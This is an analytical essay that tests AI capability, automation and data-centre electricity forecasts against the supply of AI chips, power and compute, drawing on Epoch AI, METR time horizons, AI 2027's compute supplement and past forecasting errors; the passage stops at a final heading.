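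Some of those gains are hard to repeat. Putting more applications on a server saves energy only while the server has spare capacity, and a company can move out of an inefficient building only once. Masanet and Lei warned in 2020 that demand, particularly from AI, might begin to grow faster than efficiency. The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, about 2.4 times the 2018 estimate. Their electricity use grew by an average of 13% a year over that period, and by 17% in 2025. The two estimates may differ in what they include, but that is unlikely to explain an increase this large.

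AI computing capacity is growing much faster than energy efficiency. Capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and work per watt grows 1.4-fold, so the power needed by AI chips rises about 1.8-fold a year.

AI prices have fallen as revenue has grown. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of running open models about threefold a year, on top of savings from cheaper hardware. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI laboratories' revenue has grown around threefold a year. If customers had kept buying answers of the same quality at a third of the price, tripled revenue would mean nine times as many answers. But many customers moved to better and more expensive models, so the increase is harder to calculate.

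Laboratories are also using their own models more. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, so the multiple makes the amount of computing sound larger than it is. Rents for AI chips nevertheless rose about 30% in early 2026, which suggests that efficiency was not freeing more capacity than customers wanted.

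These figures don't show how much of the growth is rebound, because the models also improved as they became cheaper, and people would have used better models more even at the old prices. A check doesn't have to separate the two effects, but its projection of customers' use has to be consistent with the efficiency gain it assumes. If answering a question takes half as much computing and customers ask three times as many questions, serving them takes 50% more chips, and fewer remain for training. A forecaster who applies the efficiency gain but holds the number of questions constant will project that serving takes half as many chips, and so will overestimate how many are left for training.

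### Does algorithmic progress need compute?

The worked example assumed that algorithmic gains don't depend on the supply of chips. If researchers need more chips to find or use better algorithms, a chip shortage would also slow the gains that are supposed to make up for it.

Gundlach and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of such a link. They trained small models with and without various innovations of the past decade. Most of these innovations cut compute by less than half, and the combined saving was under tenfold. The large gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Its advantage grew with scale. Transformers needed about 8 times less compute than LSTMs to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to larger runs gives an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute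 levels and 350-fold at 2023 levels.

A better balance between model size and training text also became more valuable as training runs grew. Together with the Transformer, it accounts for 88% of the gains that could be reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale. On this view, much of what earlier studies recorded as a steady flow of new ideas came from growing compute, which made two old ideas more effective. A developer whose runs had stopped growing in 2017 would still have gained about 77-fold from the Transformer, but would have missed the further gains that came with larger runs.

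According to Epoch AI's essay, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, but their conclusions are extrapolated to 10²³. The experiments also included no innovations after 2023 and did not test improvements in data or post-training.

Searching for new algorithms also appears to take a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. If that is typical, small experiments cannot replace large ones.

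However, Epoch AI's essay says that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and that better data is the more likely explanation. Gains from data may depend less on scale. Heavy use of compute for experiments also doesn't prove that researchers need it, since a laboratory with plenty of chips has little reason to limit its use. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can substitute for experimental compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

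AI systems that do research could make up for a shortage of human researchers, but they also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress could keep accelerating without growth in staff or compute only if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and that it is rising.

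Their model also gives a way to estimate what a link between chips and algorithms would do to a check. In it, algorithmic efficiency grows at the same rate as research effort, because both have roughly tripled each year. Research effort is an average of the growth in staff and in experimental compute, weighted by spending. Suppose each accounts for half, staff numbers keep tripling, and compute only doubles each year. Algorithmic efficiency then grows by

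√(3 × 2) ≈ 2.4-fold a year

which comes to 36-fold over four years instead of 81-fold.

If training compute also doubles each year, it grows 16-fold in four years. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, effective compute grows by a factor of 16 × 81 ≈ 1,300, and the forecast of 1,000 times more effective compute passes. At the slower algorithmic rate, the factor is 16 × 36 ≈ 580, and the forecast fails. Even if the link is this strong, the figure after four years would probably fall between the two, because the model describes steady growth over long periods and a slowdown in chips would take time to affect research.

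## Can a forecast of AI capabilities be tested the same way?

A forecast of capabilities gives a date by which AI will be able to do something, such as complete six months of a programmer's work. Testing it against the stock of chips requires converting the capability into effective compute, and then the effective compute into chips. The second conversion depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is very uncertain. The first is even less reliable, because nobody has a proven formula for how much compute a new ability will need.

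The best attempt uses a scale from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do without help. The scale rates a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's software tasks, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

### From hours of work to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute C. They conclude that the relationship is probably a power law:

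horizon = k × (A × C)^γ

where k and γ are constants. The reasoning is that horizons and research compute have both grown at steady exponential rates. If algorithms have too, each 1% of extra effective compute must have raised the horizon by the same percentage throughout.

The paper's figures imply that γ is about 0.5, so doubling the horizon takes four times as much effective compute. OpenAI's research compute grew about 3.3-fold a year and, by the paper's estimate, algorithms improved about 3.5-fold, so effective compute grew about 11.5-fold a year. The horizon grew at nearly the same rate as research compute alone.

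Suppose the horizon is forecast to rise 62.5-fold in four years, from 16 hours to 1,000 hours, or about six months of work. Algorithms that improve 3.5-fold a year would multiply effective compute by 150 over that time, and the rest of the required increase in effective compute would have to come from physical compute.

| γ | Effective compute needed | Physical compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 31,000 times | 206 times |
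| 0.5 | 3,900 times | 26 times |
| 0.6 | 980 times | 7 times |

If the chip stock keeps growing at its recent rate, a training run that uses a constant share of it will get 39 times as much compute after four years. The forecast therefore passes if γ is 0.5 or 0.6 but fails badly if γ is 0.4. A small change in γ affects the result more than any plausible error in the count of chips.

The evidence for a constant γ is modest. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because models in a family share nearly the same algorithms. They had direct measurements on METR's tasks only for Llama, and those were less careful than usual. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in the 30 data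 points.

The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicts. One explanation is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, so the largest had too little text for its size. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. But the correction may not explain all of the flattening, and if γ falls as models grow, long horizons will need much more compute than the formula predicts.

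The scale also covers only software tasks and a 50% success rate. A forecast that AI will replace accountants, or work unsupervised, needs a further conversion, for which there is even less evidence.

### If compute grows more slowly

In the same model, the growth rate of the horizon falls in proportion to the growth rate of compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress comes from experiments and that compute limits those experiments, so slower growth in compute slows the growth of both factors in effective compute.

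In the example above, the horizon has to double six times, which takes three and a half years at seven months per doubling. If the growth rate of compute halves, from 3.3-fold to about 1.8-fold a year, each doubling takes 14 months and the forecast comes true after seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models then reach a horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If they must succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time, the delay grows from four years to seven. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so more of the growth needed to reach one month happens after the slowdown begins.

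These dates depend on leaving researchers out of the model. An appendix to the paper adds them, and the result changes if their number keeps growing when compute growth slows. If researchers and compute contribute equally to algorithmic progress, and the number of researchers keeps growing as fast as compute used to, halving the growth of compute lengthens the doubling time from seven months to about 11, rather than 14. AI systems that can do research would further weaken the link between compute and progress. The paper excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more chips.

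Epoch AI's observation that capabilities recently improved without much growth in training compute is also some evidence against the model. It doesn't clearly refute the model, which counts experiments as well as training runs, because OpenAI's total compute was growing about fourfold a year.

### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), estimates how many chips would exist by then and who would use them. It projects that the world's stock will grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

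Dean gets this 2.2-fold annual growth by multiplying two rates. Each year, chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per square millimetre of silicon, in line with past progress, and factories make 1.65 times as much chip area.

The figure of 1.65 comes from packaging and HBM. Suppliers of both had expanded about 2.5-fold in 2024 and planned to grow about 1.6-fold a year. Dean expected them to beat those plans and double their output each year. He then divided that growth factor by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package and newer memory harder to stack. He thought processor wafers would not be a limit before the end of 2027, since AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm capacity in 2023. After that, he expected wafers to slow the growth of chip area to about 1.25-fold a year.

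Much of this reasoning has held up. Growth of 2.5-fold in 2024 and twofold in 2025 would have increased packaging capacity fivefold, and TSMC's actually grew about 4.8-fold. But capacity plans for 2026 imply growth of only about 1.4-fold, and wafer supply is tightening sooner than Dean expected.

The total can be tested directly. The table's figures for the end of 2026 and 2027 are extrapolated from quarterly sales, with sales growing by a factor of 2 to 2.5 a year. The running stock is calculated with an assumed three-month installation delay.

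| End of year | Dean's forecast (million H100e) | Sold (million H100e) | Running (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 | About 7 | |
| 2025 | 18 | 20 | 16 |
| 2026 | 40 | 45–49 | 37–39 |
| 2027 | 100 | 95–123 | 79–98 |

The forecast for 2025 falls between the number of chips sold and the number running, and the forecast for 2026 probably will too. This success is partly luck, because two errors nearly cancelled. Dean's starting figure for the stock at the end of 2024 was about a quarter too high, but the stock grew threefold in 2025 instead of the 2.1-fold in his table. His 100 million for 2027 remains plausible if sales keep roughly doubling each year.

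The power estimate was less accurate. Dean assumed AI data centres would need 15 GW at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's later estimate for all the chips sold was 30 GW. He allowed 750 watts per H100e, while Epoch AI's figures imply 1,500. If work per watt improves 40% a year from that level, 100 million H100e would need about 77 GW in 2027, compared with Dean's 62 GW.

Dean allows for Chinese factories, though his production model follows TSMC and SK Hynix and assumes that the rest of the market grows at the same pace. He gives China about 12% of the world's compute in 2027, including domestic chips about three years behind Nvidia's. Chinese output is also too small to change the world total much. Huawei made chips worth about 530,000 H100e in 2025. Even if its output quadrupled in 2026 and again in 2027, it would add less than 11 million H100e over the two years. Leaving out Chinese factories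 would matter more in a forecast of what Chinese developers can do.

### From the world's chips to one company's AI

The scenario depends on one leading company having a large share of these chips. Dean projects that this share will rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 15–20% (15 to 20 million H100e) at the end of 2027. OpenAI, his example, already used about 11% of the running stock at the end of 2025.

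OpenAI also expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12 GW, and computing per watt improves 40% a year, its 1.74 million H100e would grow to about 21 million. The projected share therefore looks realistic if OpenAI can pay for it.

Dean is less confident about how the company would divide its chips and calls that part a best guess. The table compares his estimates for 2024 with those for the last quarter of 2027.

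| Use | 2024 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 4% |

The shift of compute away from customers had not begun by late 2025. Dean expected serving customers to use 30% of the company's compute that year, but Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) estimates that OpenAI used about 44% of its compute to run models.

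Training runs also seem to have been smaller than the scenario assumed. Dean projects one run of 10²⁷ FLOP ending in May 2025 and another of 4 × 10²⁷ ending in February 2026. Grok 4, the largest run with a published estimate, used half as much compute as the first and came out two months after that run was supposed to end. The long-term trend implies about 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2025, a quarter of the compute Dean projects for the February run. Larger runs may have gone unrecorded, but there is no sign that the largest runs arrived on schedule, as the chips roughly did.

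Even if the scenario's chip forecast proved exactly right, that would not confirm its main claim. During 2027, its AI systems go from coding better than any human to superintelligence, while total training compute only doubles, from 2 × 10²⁸ to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If γ is 0.5, doubling the compute would lengthen the time horizon by about 40%. Nearly all the remaining improvement has to come from better algorithms. The scenario attributes these to AI systems doing the research, which make progress 4 times faster early in the year and 2,000 times faster at the end, and counting H100e can't test those multipliers.

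### How many AI workers could run at once?

Forecasts of mass automation are easier to test, because they require a certain amount of AI work:

number of AI workers = computing capacity for running models ÷ capacity each worker needs

The second quantity depends on what counts as a worker. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) distinguishes an AI agent that works 40 hours a week from a chat assistant, which spends most of its time waiting for the next instruction. One chip can therefore serve many more chat users than full-time agents.

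Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers in 2025, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. It started from 480,000 H100e for running models. These chips could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day at 5% to 30% of their peak rate. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

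An estimate based on usage figures was similar. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for other customers brings the total to 20 trillion a day. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median estimate of 19 trillion.

Dividing by a worker's daily output is much harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But a token of human thought may not be worth the same as a token from GPT-5. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what took a person an hour.

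| Measure of a day's work | Tokens per worker per day | OpenAI's digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |

An older method divides the available compute by the computing power of a human brain instead of counting tokens. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, OpenAI's chips would equal about 100,000 people working around the clock. Epoch AI describes this as 500 times lower than its own estimate, though its figures differ by a factor of about 70. Estimates for the same chips range from 100,000 workers using the brain method to 80 million using the speed of thought.

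### Fast workers or many workers

The number of copies also depends on how fast each one runs. Dean considers 1,000 future chips, each with the computing power of 100 H100s, running a model with 10 trillion parameters that takes up 5 terabytes of memory. Each chip has room left for the working memory of about 440 copies, so together the chips can run about 440,000 copies, each at 45 tokens a second.

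The company could instead spread each instance of the model over ten chips and run only ten copies on it. That leaves 1,000 copies, each writing 1,350 tokens a second. The copies are 30 times faster, but their combined output falls from 20 million tokens a second to 1.4 million.

For late 2027, Dean's detailed table lists 600,000 copies, each writing 430 tokens a second, while his summary gives about a million copies. Readers who picture each copy as one person will underestimate the amount of work with either number, because 430 tokens a second is about 50 times the speed of human thought.

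H100e leaves out memory, so it is a poor measure here. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a GB300, the version of Nvidia's B300 sold in large connected systems, has eight times the capacity of an H200 on Epoch AI's inference index. In H100e, the ratio is only 2.5. But the index is theoretical, and when Epoch AI checked it with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half of the calculated output.

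Analysts also disagree about which chips to count. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it. This can be checked quickly, because training takes about three times as many operations per token as running a model. The same chips could therefore generate about three tokens for every token of training data in the time it took to train the model.

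The 2030 training run would use 800 trillion tokens and last about six months. Afterwards, the same chips could generate 2,400 trillion tokens in six months, or 13 trillion a day. That equals the output of 55 million people if measured by the speed of thought, or 1.6 to 16 million by the METR measure. Chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them, so the number would be lower, but "millions" is consistent with the hardware. A forecast in which AI runs on most of the world's chips would allow many more.

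### Testing a forecast of mass automation

The most recent worldwide count, Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), estimates how many GB300s manufacturers could build with the HBM shipped from 2025 to 2027, and multiplies that by the number of agents each chip can run. For today's most capable models, the result is 33 to 171 million agents running at once, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Since agents can work 168 hours a week, they would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

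Switching to a model that needs less compute changes the answer more than the range does. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers.

Li and Bye's later estimate gives fewer workers per H100e than the 2025 one. The 2025 estimate of 7 million workers on OpenAI's 480,000 H100e comes to about 15 workers per H100e. If the chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 total about 100 million H100e, Li and Bye's figures for top models come to between 1.4 and 7 workers per H100e. One reason for the difference is that Li and Bye count hours, while the 2025 estimate counts output, and an agent may do more in an hour than a person.

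Suppose a forecast says that AI will do all the work of America's roughly 100 million knowledge workers by the end of 2027. If every chip ran top models to do this work, they could supply enough hours. But developers also need chips for research and training. If only 20% of the hardware were available, it could supply the hours of 28 to 140 million employees, and the forecast would pass only if the true figure were about 100 million or more. The forecast would pass easily with the cheaper model, if that model could do the work.

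The hours are the easy part of the requirement to meet. The model must also be able to do the job, and running a hundred million copies of a model that can't do it won't help. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee.

Customers may not want so many agents either. Li and Bye calculate that leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold. But if 20% of the hardware were used to serve customers at current prices, revenue would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. Unless demand grows faster or prices fall, much of the capacity will have no paying customers.

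Falling prices alone could close that gap. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 47% a quarter since 2023. After five more quarters at that rate, the same work would bring in only $110 to $220 billion, although many customers would probably move to better and more expensive models.

### Does compute set the pace?

A check on chips can rule out some capability forecasts. A scenario that needed a billion H100e by December 2027 would fail, because even 2.5-fold growth in sales gives about 123 million. A forecast of a billion agents running on today's top models by then would fail too, unless each agent came to need much less hardware.

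Testing a forecast against stocks of chips, electricity and data can't rule out a new method that needs little compute. If a human brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs about 6 × 10²³ operations in its first 20 years, roughly a thirtieth as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and this count leaves out what evolution contributed before birth. But if the figure is even roughly right, a far more efficient way of learning is physically possible, and we can't predict from the stock of chips when someone will find it.

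How much weight that possibility deserves depends on what has driven progress so far. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, compute drives nearly all of it, directly through training and indirectly through experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI calls compute growth the key physical trend behind frontier progress, though he expects progress to continue when that growth slows. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that AI advanced so quickly because developers could draw on existing resources, including a huge graphics chip industry and vast amounts of digital text. On that view, progress should slow as the unused resources run out.

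That article probably overstates the growth in chips. It puts the rise in AI computing capacity since the beginning of 2022 at 1,000-fold. At the rate of 3.3-fold a year in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, capacity would have grown about 170-fold by the spring of 2026.

Those who expect AI to automate its own research think software could replace chips as the main source of progress. *AI 2027* depends on this, but chips still matter in its compute supplement. Dean gives experiments 35% of the leading company's compute because he expects them to become an increasingly serious bottleneck once AI systems supply the research labour. In a July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, Phil Trammell adds that even millions of automated researchers may make slow progress if they can't divide up their work and combine the results. Neither camp's chip count includes this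 limit.

Past data can't settle the disagreement, because compute, research staff and datasets all grew together. A slowdown in compute growth would be a better test. If the growth rate halved and the doubling time of horizons rose from seven months towards 14, that would support Whitfill and colleagues. If horizons instead kept growing at their old pace for several years, a stock of chips would be a poor guide to capabilities.

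## When have such checks given the wrong answer?

In July 2025, the Boston consulting firm London Economics International argued that American utilities were expecting too many data centres. Its report, *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections*, compares the utilities' forecasts with the number of AI chips the world could make. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental legal group, commissioned it. The firm concluded that the forecast data centres would need more than 90% of the world's new AI chips and that the forecasts were not credible. Chip sales since then show that the test was badly wrong, though many of the planned data centres may still never open.

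### How the firm reached 90%

The firm first added up the growth in data-centre demand that grid operators and utilities expected. Public forecasts covered 77% of the American power sector. They put data-centre demand at a little under 9 GW in 2024 and 65 GW in 2030, an increase of about 57 GW.

Next, it estimated how much power a data centre needs for each AI chip. An H100's rating of 700 watts reproduces its figures:

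700 W ÷ 0.59 × 1.2 ≈ 1,420 W

Dividing by 0.59 allows for storage, networking and other equipment, and multiplying by 1.2 allows for cooling and electrical losses. The firm assumed that the resulting power per chip would grow 3% a year from 2023, reaching just over 1,500 watts in 2025 and 1,750 in 2030. Dividing the growth in demand by these figures gives 5.8 million chips a year, or about 35 million over six years.

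For supply, it started from the 3.85 million data-centre GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped in 2023. It applied growth of 19% for 2024, 11% for 2025, 10% a year to 2028 and 7.6% a year after that. At those rates, output reaches 7.9 million chips in 2030, average growth of 10.7% a year. All the chips made from 2025 to 2030 would need 63 GW, and the American forecasts would account for 57 GW of that.

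The firm tried to make the test easy to pass. It used the lowest forecast where a utility published several, left out regions with no public data, and took growth rates from the high end of industry estimates. But those growth estimates were for the whole semiconductor industry, so even the highest was far too low for AI chips.

### What chipmakers shipped

The firm's growth rates imply 5.1 million chips in 2025. Nvidia alone had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October, most of them in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips in 2025 and that Google spent roughly $12 billion on TPUs, enough for 2 to 3 million at $4,000 to $6,000 each. Huawei made about 800,000 chips. Adding Nvidia's older chips, its November and December sales, and AMD's chips brings the total above 8 million, more than the firm expected for 2030.

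The firm also underestimated supply in gigawatts. Epoch AI puts the power needed by all AI chips sold through 2025 at 30 GW. The stock's computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025 while capacity per watt rose by about 40%, so about half of the 30 GW was added that year. Both columns of the table use the firm's overheads of about twice the chips' rated power, instead of Epoch AI's 2.5 times.

| | The firm's projection | Later estimate |
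|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in 2025 | 5.1 million | More than 8 million |
| Power for chips made in 2025 | 7.7 GW | About 13 GW |
| Power for chips made in 2026 | 8.7 GW | About 16 GW, on the present trend |
| Total for both years | 16 GW | About 29 GW |

Two years of production will therefore supply nearly half of the 63 GW that the firm expected in six.

London Economics International also argued that the forecasts were too high for 2025. The forecasts required over 6 million chips in the United States that year, while the world had received only 3.85 million in 2023. Six million chips at 1,500 watts each need 9 GW. If 72% of the 13 GW went to the United States, in line with customs records for AI computing since 2022, the country received enough chips for about 9 GW. Many of these chips were not yet running at the end of the year, but chipmakers had produced roughly what the forecasts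 required.

### The wrong industry

The growth rates came from forecasts of semiconductor revenue, foundry revenue and total wafer capacity. These forecasts cover chips for phones, cars and washing machines as well as AI. AI chips were a small part of the industry and could grow much faster than the whole.

The firm had better evidence available. The TechInsights study behind the figure of 3.85 million GPUs for 2023 also counted 2.67 million for 2022 (Data Center Dynamics, 2024). That is growth of 44% in one year, and two more years at that rate would have given about 8 million GPUs in 2025.

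Nvidia's accounts showed even faster growth, with revenue from computing products for data centres rising from $38.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 to $102.3 billion in the next. The firm assumed that output grew 19% over roughly the same period, although it cited Nvidia's annual report for the second of those years as evidence of where Nvidia's customers were.

Suppliers had expanded too, with TSMC more than doubling its capacity for CoWoS packaging in 2024, according to Epoch AI. A projection of 11% growth for 2025 therefore required an abrupt slowdown, and the firm gave no reason to expect one in AI chips specifically. Chip production has limits of its own, though, so nobody could have known in July 2025 how long the rapid growth would last.

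The firm made a similar mistake about the American share of AI computing. It cited the United States' 42 GW of the world's 97 GW of data-centre capacity in 2024, and the 53% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest fiscal year that came from customers elsewhere. But the capacity figures include ordinary data centres, and the revenue figure depends on where Nvidia sends the bill. A customer billed in Singapore may install the chips in Texas. The American share of AI computing is closer to three-quarters, so a forecast that needed 60% or 70% of the world's AI chips to be in the United States would not be suspicious.

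### Large and small chips in one count

The count for 2023 had a different problem because it probably included many GPUs smaller than the A100 and H100. Nvidia's L4, for example, is rated at 72 watts, about a tenth of an H100's power. According to eTeknix's *Nvidia Ships Nearly 4 Million Data-Center GPUs in 2023*, TechInsights put Nvidia's revenue from data-center GPUs at $36.2 billion, which is about $9,600 for each of the 3.76 million units. That average is too low for a count made up of only A100s and H100s, since Epoch AI estimates that an A100 cost $10,000 to $15,000 at the time and an H100 about $30,000.

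London Economics International nevertheless treated every unit as an H100. At 1,420 watts each, the 2023 chips would have needed 5.5 GW. By Epoch AI's count, chipmakers sold the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s in 2022 and 2023 combined. With London Economics International's overheads, those chips would need only 2 to 4 GW, depending on how many were A100s, which use more power for the same amount of computing.

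The count also left out chips that companies design for themselves. CRN's *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year* (2024) reports that TechInsights counted 2 million Google TPUs in 2023 and another 500,000 chips from designers other than Nvidia and Google, which brings the total to 6.3 million.

The starting point therefore undercounted chips but overstated power. Overstating power made supply look larger and hid part of the error in the growth rate. If the firm had corrected only the starting point, its projection for 2025 would have been even further below what makers shipped.

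### Did power per chip rise faster than 3% a year?

The rated power of Nvidia's main chips rose about ten times as fast. It went from 700 watts for the H100 to 1,400 watts for the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB300 systems, which arrived less than three years later. That is growth of nearly 30% a year. With the firm's overheads included, each GB300 chip needs about 2,850 watts, already over 60% more than the figure for 2030.

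The 3% is the yearly growth in power per square millimetre of silicon, which rose from 0.49 watts in 2016 to 0.63 in 2024. The firm held chip size constant because a wafer yields fewer chips if each one is larger. That would have been sound if the firm had measured supply in wafers, but it measured supply in chips, and a Blackwell chip contains about twice as much silicon as an H100. It therefore counted a million Blackwells the same as a million H100s, although the Blackwells need about twice the power.

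Still, 1,500 watts was a reasonable average for all AI chips. Dividing Epoch AI's 30 GW by the roughly 20 million chips sold by late 2025 gives 1,500 watts each, or about 1,200 with the firm's overheads. Millions of smaller chips from Google and Amazon bring the average below the power of Nvidia's large ones. A check could use the average if it counted all makers' chips, or the higher Nvidia figure if it counted only Nvidia's.

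### The same check with later figures

Suppose world production stays at the 2026 level until 2030. Chips made from 2025 to 2030 would then need

13 GW + 5 × 16 GW = 93 GW

and the 57 GW in the utilities' forecasts would be 61% of that. This is less than the recent American share, so the forecasts pass even if production stops growing.

They pass only narrowly under that assumption. If demand in the missing 23% of the power sector grows in proportion, the national increase is 74 GW, or 80% of the supply. Production would have to grow about 6% a year after 2026 to lower that share to 72%. Data centres also rarely run every chip at full power, so 57 GW of actual demand would require somewhat more chips than this calculation allows for. But AI chip production has been growing many times faster than 6% a year.

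Chip supply therefore gives little reason to reject the forecasts, though developers may still build fewer data centres or build them in other countries.

### Phantom demand

London Economics International treated its result as further evidence that developers were asking several utilities to connect the same data centre, and made the same link in its press release, *LEI finds headline US data center energy demand could not be supported* (2025). The chip count no longer supports this claim, but there is direct evidence for it.

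A developer can often request a grid connection cheaply and wait to sign a binding contract until it knows what the connection will cost and when the power will arrive, so it makes sense to apply in several places and build in one. Public-interest groups told the federal energy regulator that the grid operator PJM has no way to check whether two utilities have included the same project in their forecasts. A former Google engineering director estimated that developers request five to ten connections for every data centre they build.

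Stricter rules show how many applicants are serious. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that AEP Ohio's queue fell from 30 GW to 13 GW after the utility added requirements in 2025. Some of the 17 GW may have been real projects that could not meet the new terms, so the fall does not measure duplication exactly.

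The most detailed estimate comes from Australia, where developers had requested 44 GW of grid connections while data centres used an average of 0.45 GW. Oxford Economics' *Estimating Data Centre ‘Phantom Demand’* (2025) concludes that six of every seven megawatts requested are "phantom demand", which will not appear on the grid.

Oxford Economics and the national market operator reached this figure in stages. Network companies considered 14 GW of the requests unlikely to proceed. The analysts then removed projects without enough evidence of progress, such as approvals, and looked for duplicates. If three developers had each applied to build the same 200 MW site for one prospective tenant, they kept one application. This left 7.9 GW. Finally, they compared the remaining projects with forecast Australian demand, which required only about 6 GW of them.

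That last step depends on the demand forecast being right. The screening alone removes 82% of the requests. Oxford Economics doesn't say how many of these were duplicates, so "phantom" requests are not necessarily duplicates. Amazon's cloud division, a large builder of data centres, paid for the research and may benefit if planners worry less about its industry's demand.

Real projects also draw less power than they request. Once fully occupied, the 6 GW would draw about 2.8 GW on average, or about 6% of the 44 GW. Large cloud companies take about 15 years to fill a site.

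The right discount for a forecast depends on how much the utility has already removed, so applying the Australian ratio to the American forecasts would be wrong. The 44 GW is a total of requests, while many American utilities had already reduced the requests in their forecasts to allow for projects that fail. Keeping one-seventh of the 57 GW would leave 8 GW of growth over six years, less than the AI chips the United States received in 2025 alone could use.

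Forecasts that are too high can cost customers a lot of money. The Bulletin reports that planners in the American Northwest assumed electricity demand would keep growing 7% a year, and began building five nuclear plants in the 1970s. Demand fell far short of the forecast, the builders finished only one plant, and in 1983 they defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. London Economics International was right to look for a way to test the utilities' forecasts, but screening the requests, as in Australia, would have been a better test.

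### The internet and 8% of American electricity

An earlier error went in the opposite direction and greatly overstated how much electricity computing used. In 1999, the consultant Mark Mills published *The Internet Begins with Coal* for the Greening Earth Society, a group set up by coal-burning utilities. He estimated that the internet used 8% of American electricity. In a *Forbes* article that year, he and Peter Huber put the share for all computing at 13% and suggested that the digital economy could use half of the country's electricity within a decade.

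Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the estimate one category of equipment at a time and concluded that it was about eight times too high. One mistake was assuming that a personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, when a typical computer and monitor drew less than 200.

The laboratory followed this with a fuller inventory in 2001, in which Kawamoto and colleagues found that all office and network equipment in the United States used about 74 TWh a year, or 2% of the country's electricity. The original claim therefore could not be right even if every office computer and printer counted as internet equipment.

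The projection for the following decade also failed. Koomey later estimated that American data centres used about 2% of the country's electricity in 2010. The forecast had covered more than data centres, but total electricity use had not risen as it implied. Masanet and Lei found that efficiency gains then kept data centres' energy use almost flat until 2018.

The people who refuted the claim used Mills's basic method, multiplying the number of machines by the power each one uses and the time it runs. Their result was better because they used measured power and checked each category against other data. Current estimates of AI's electricity use depend on the same three quantities.

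### A trend that had to end

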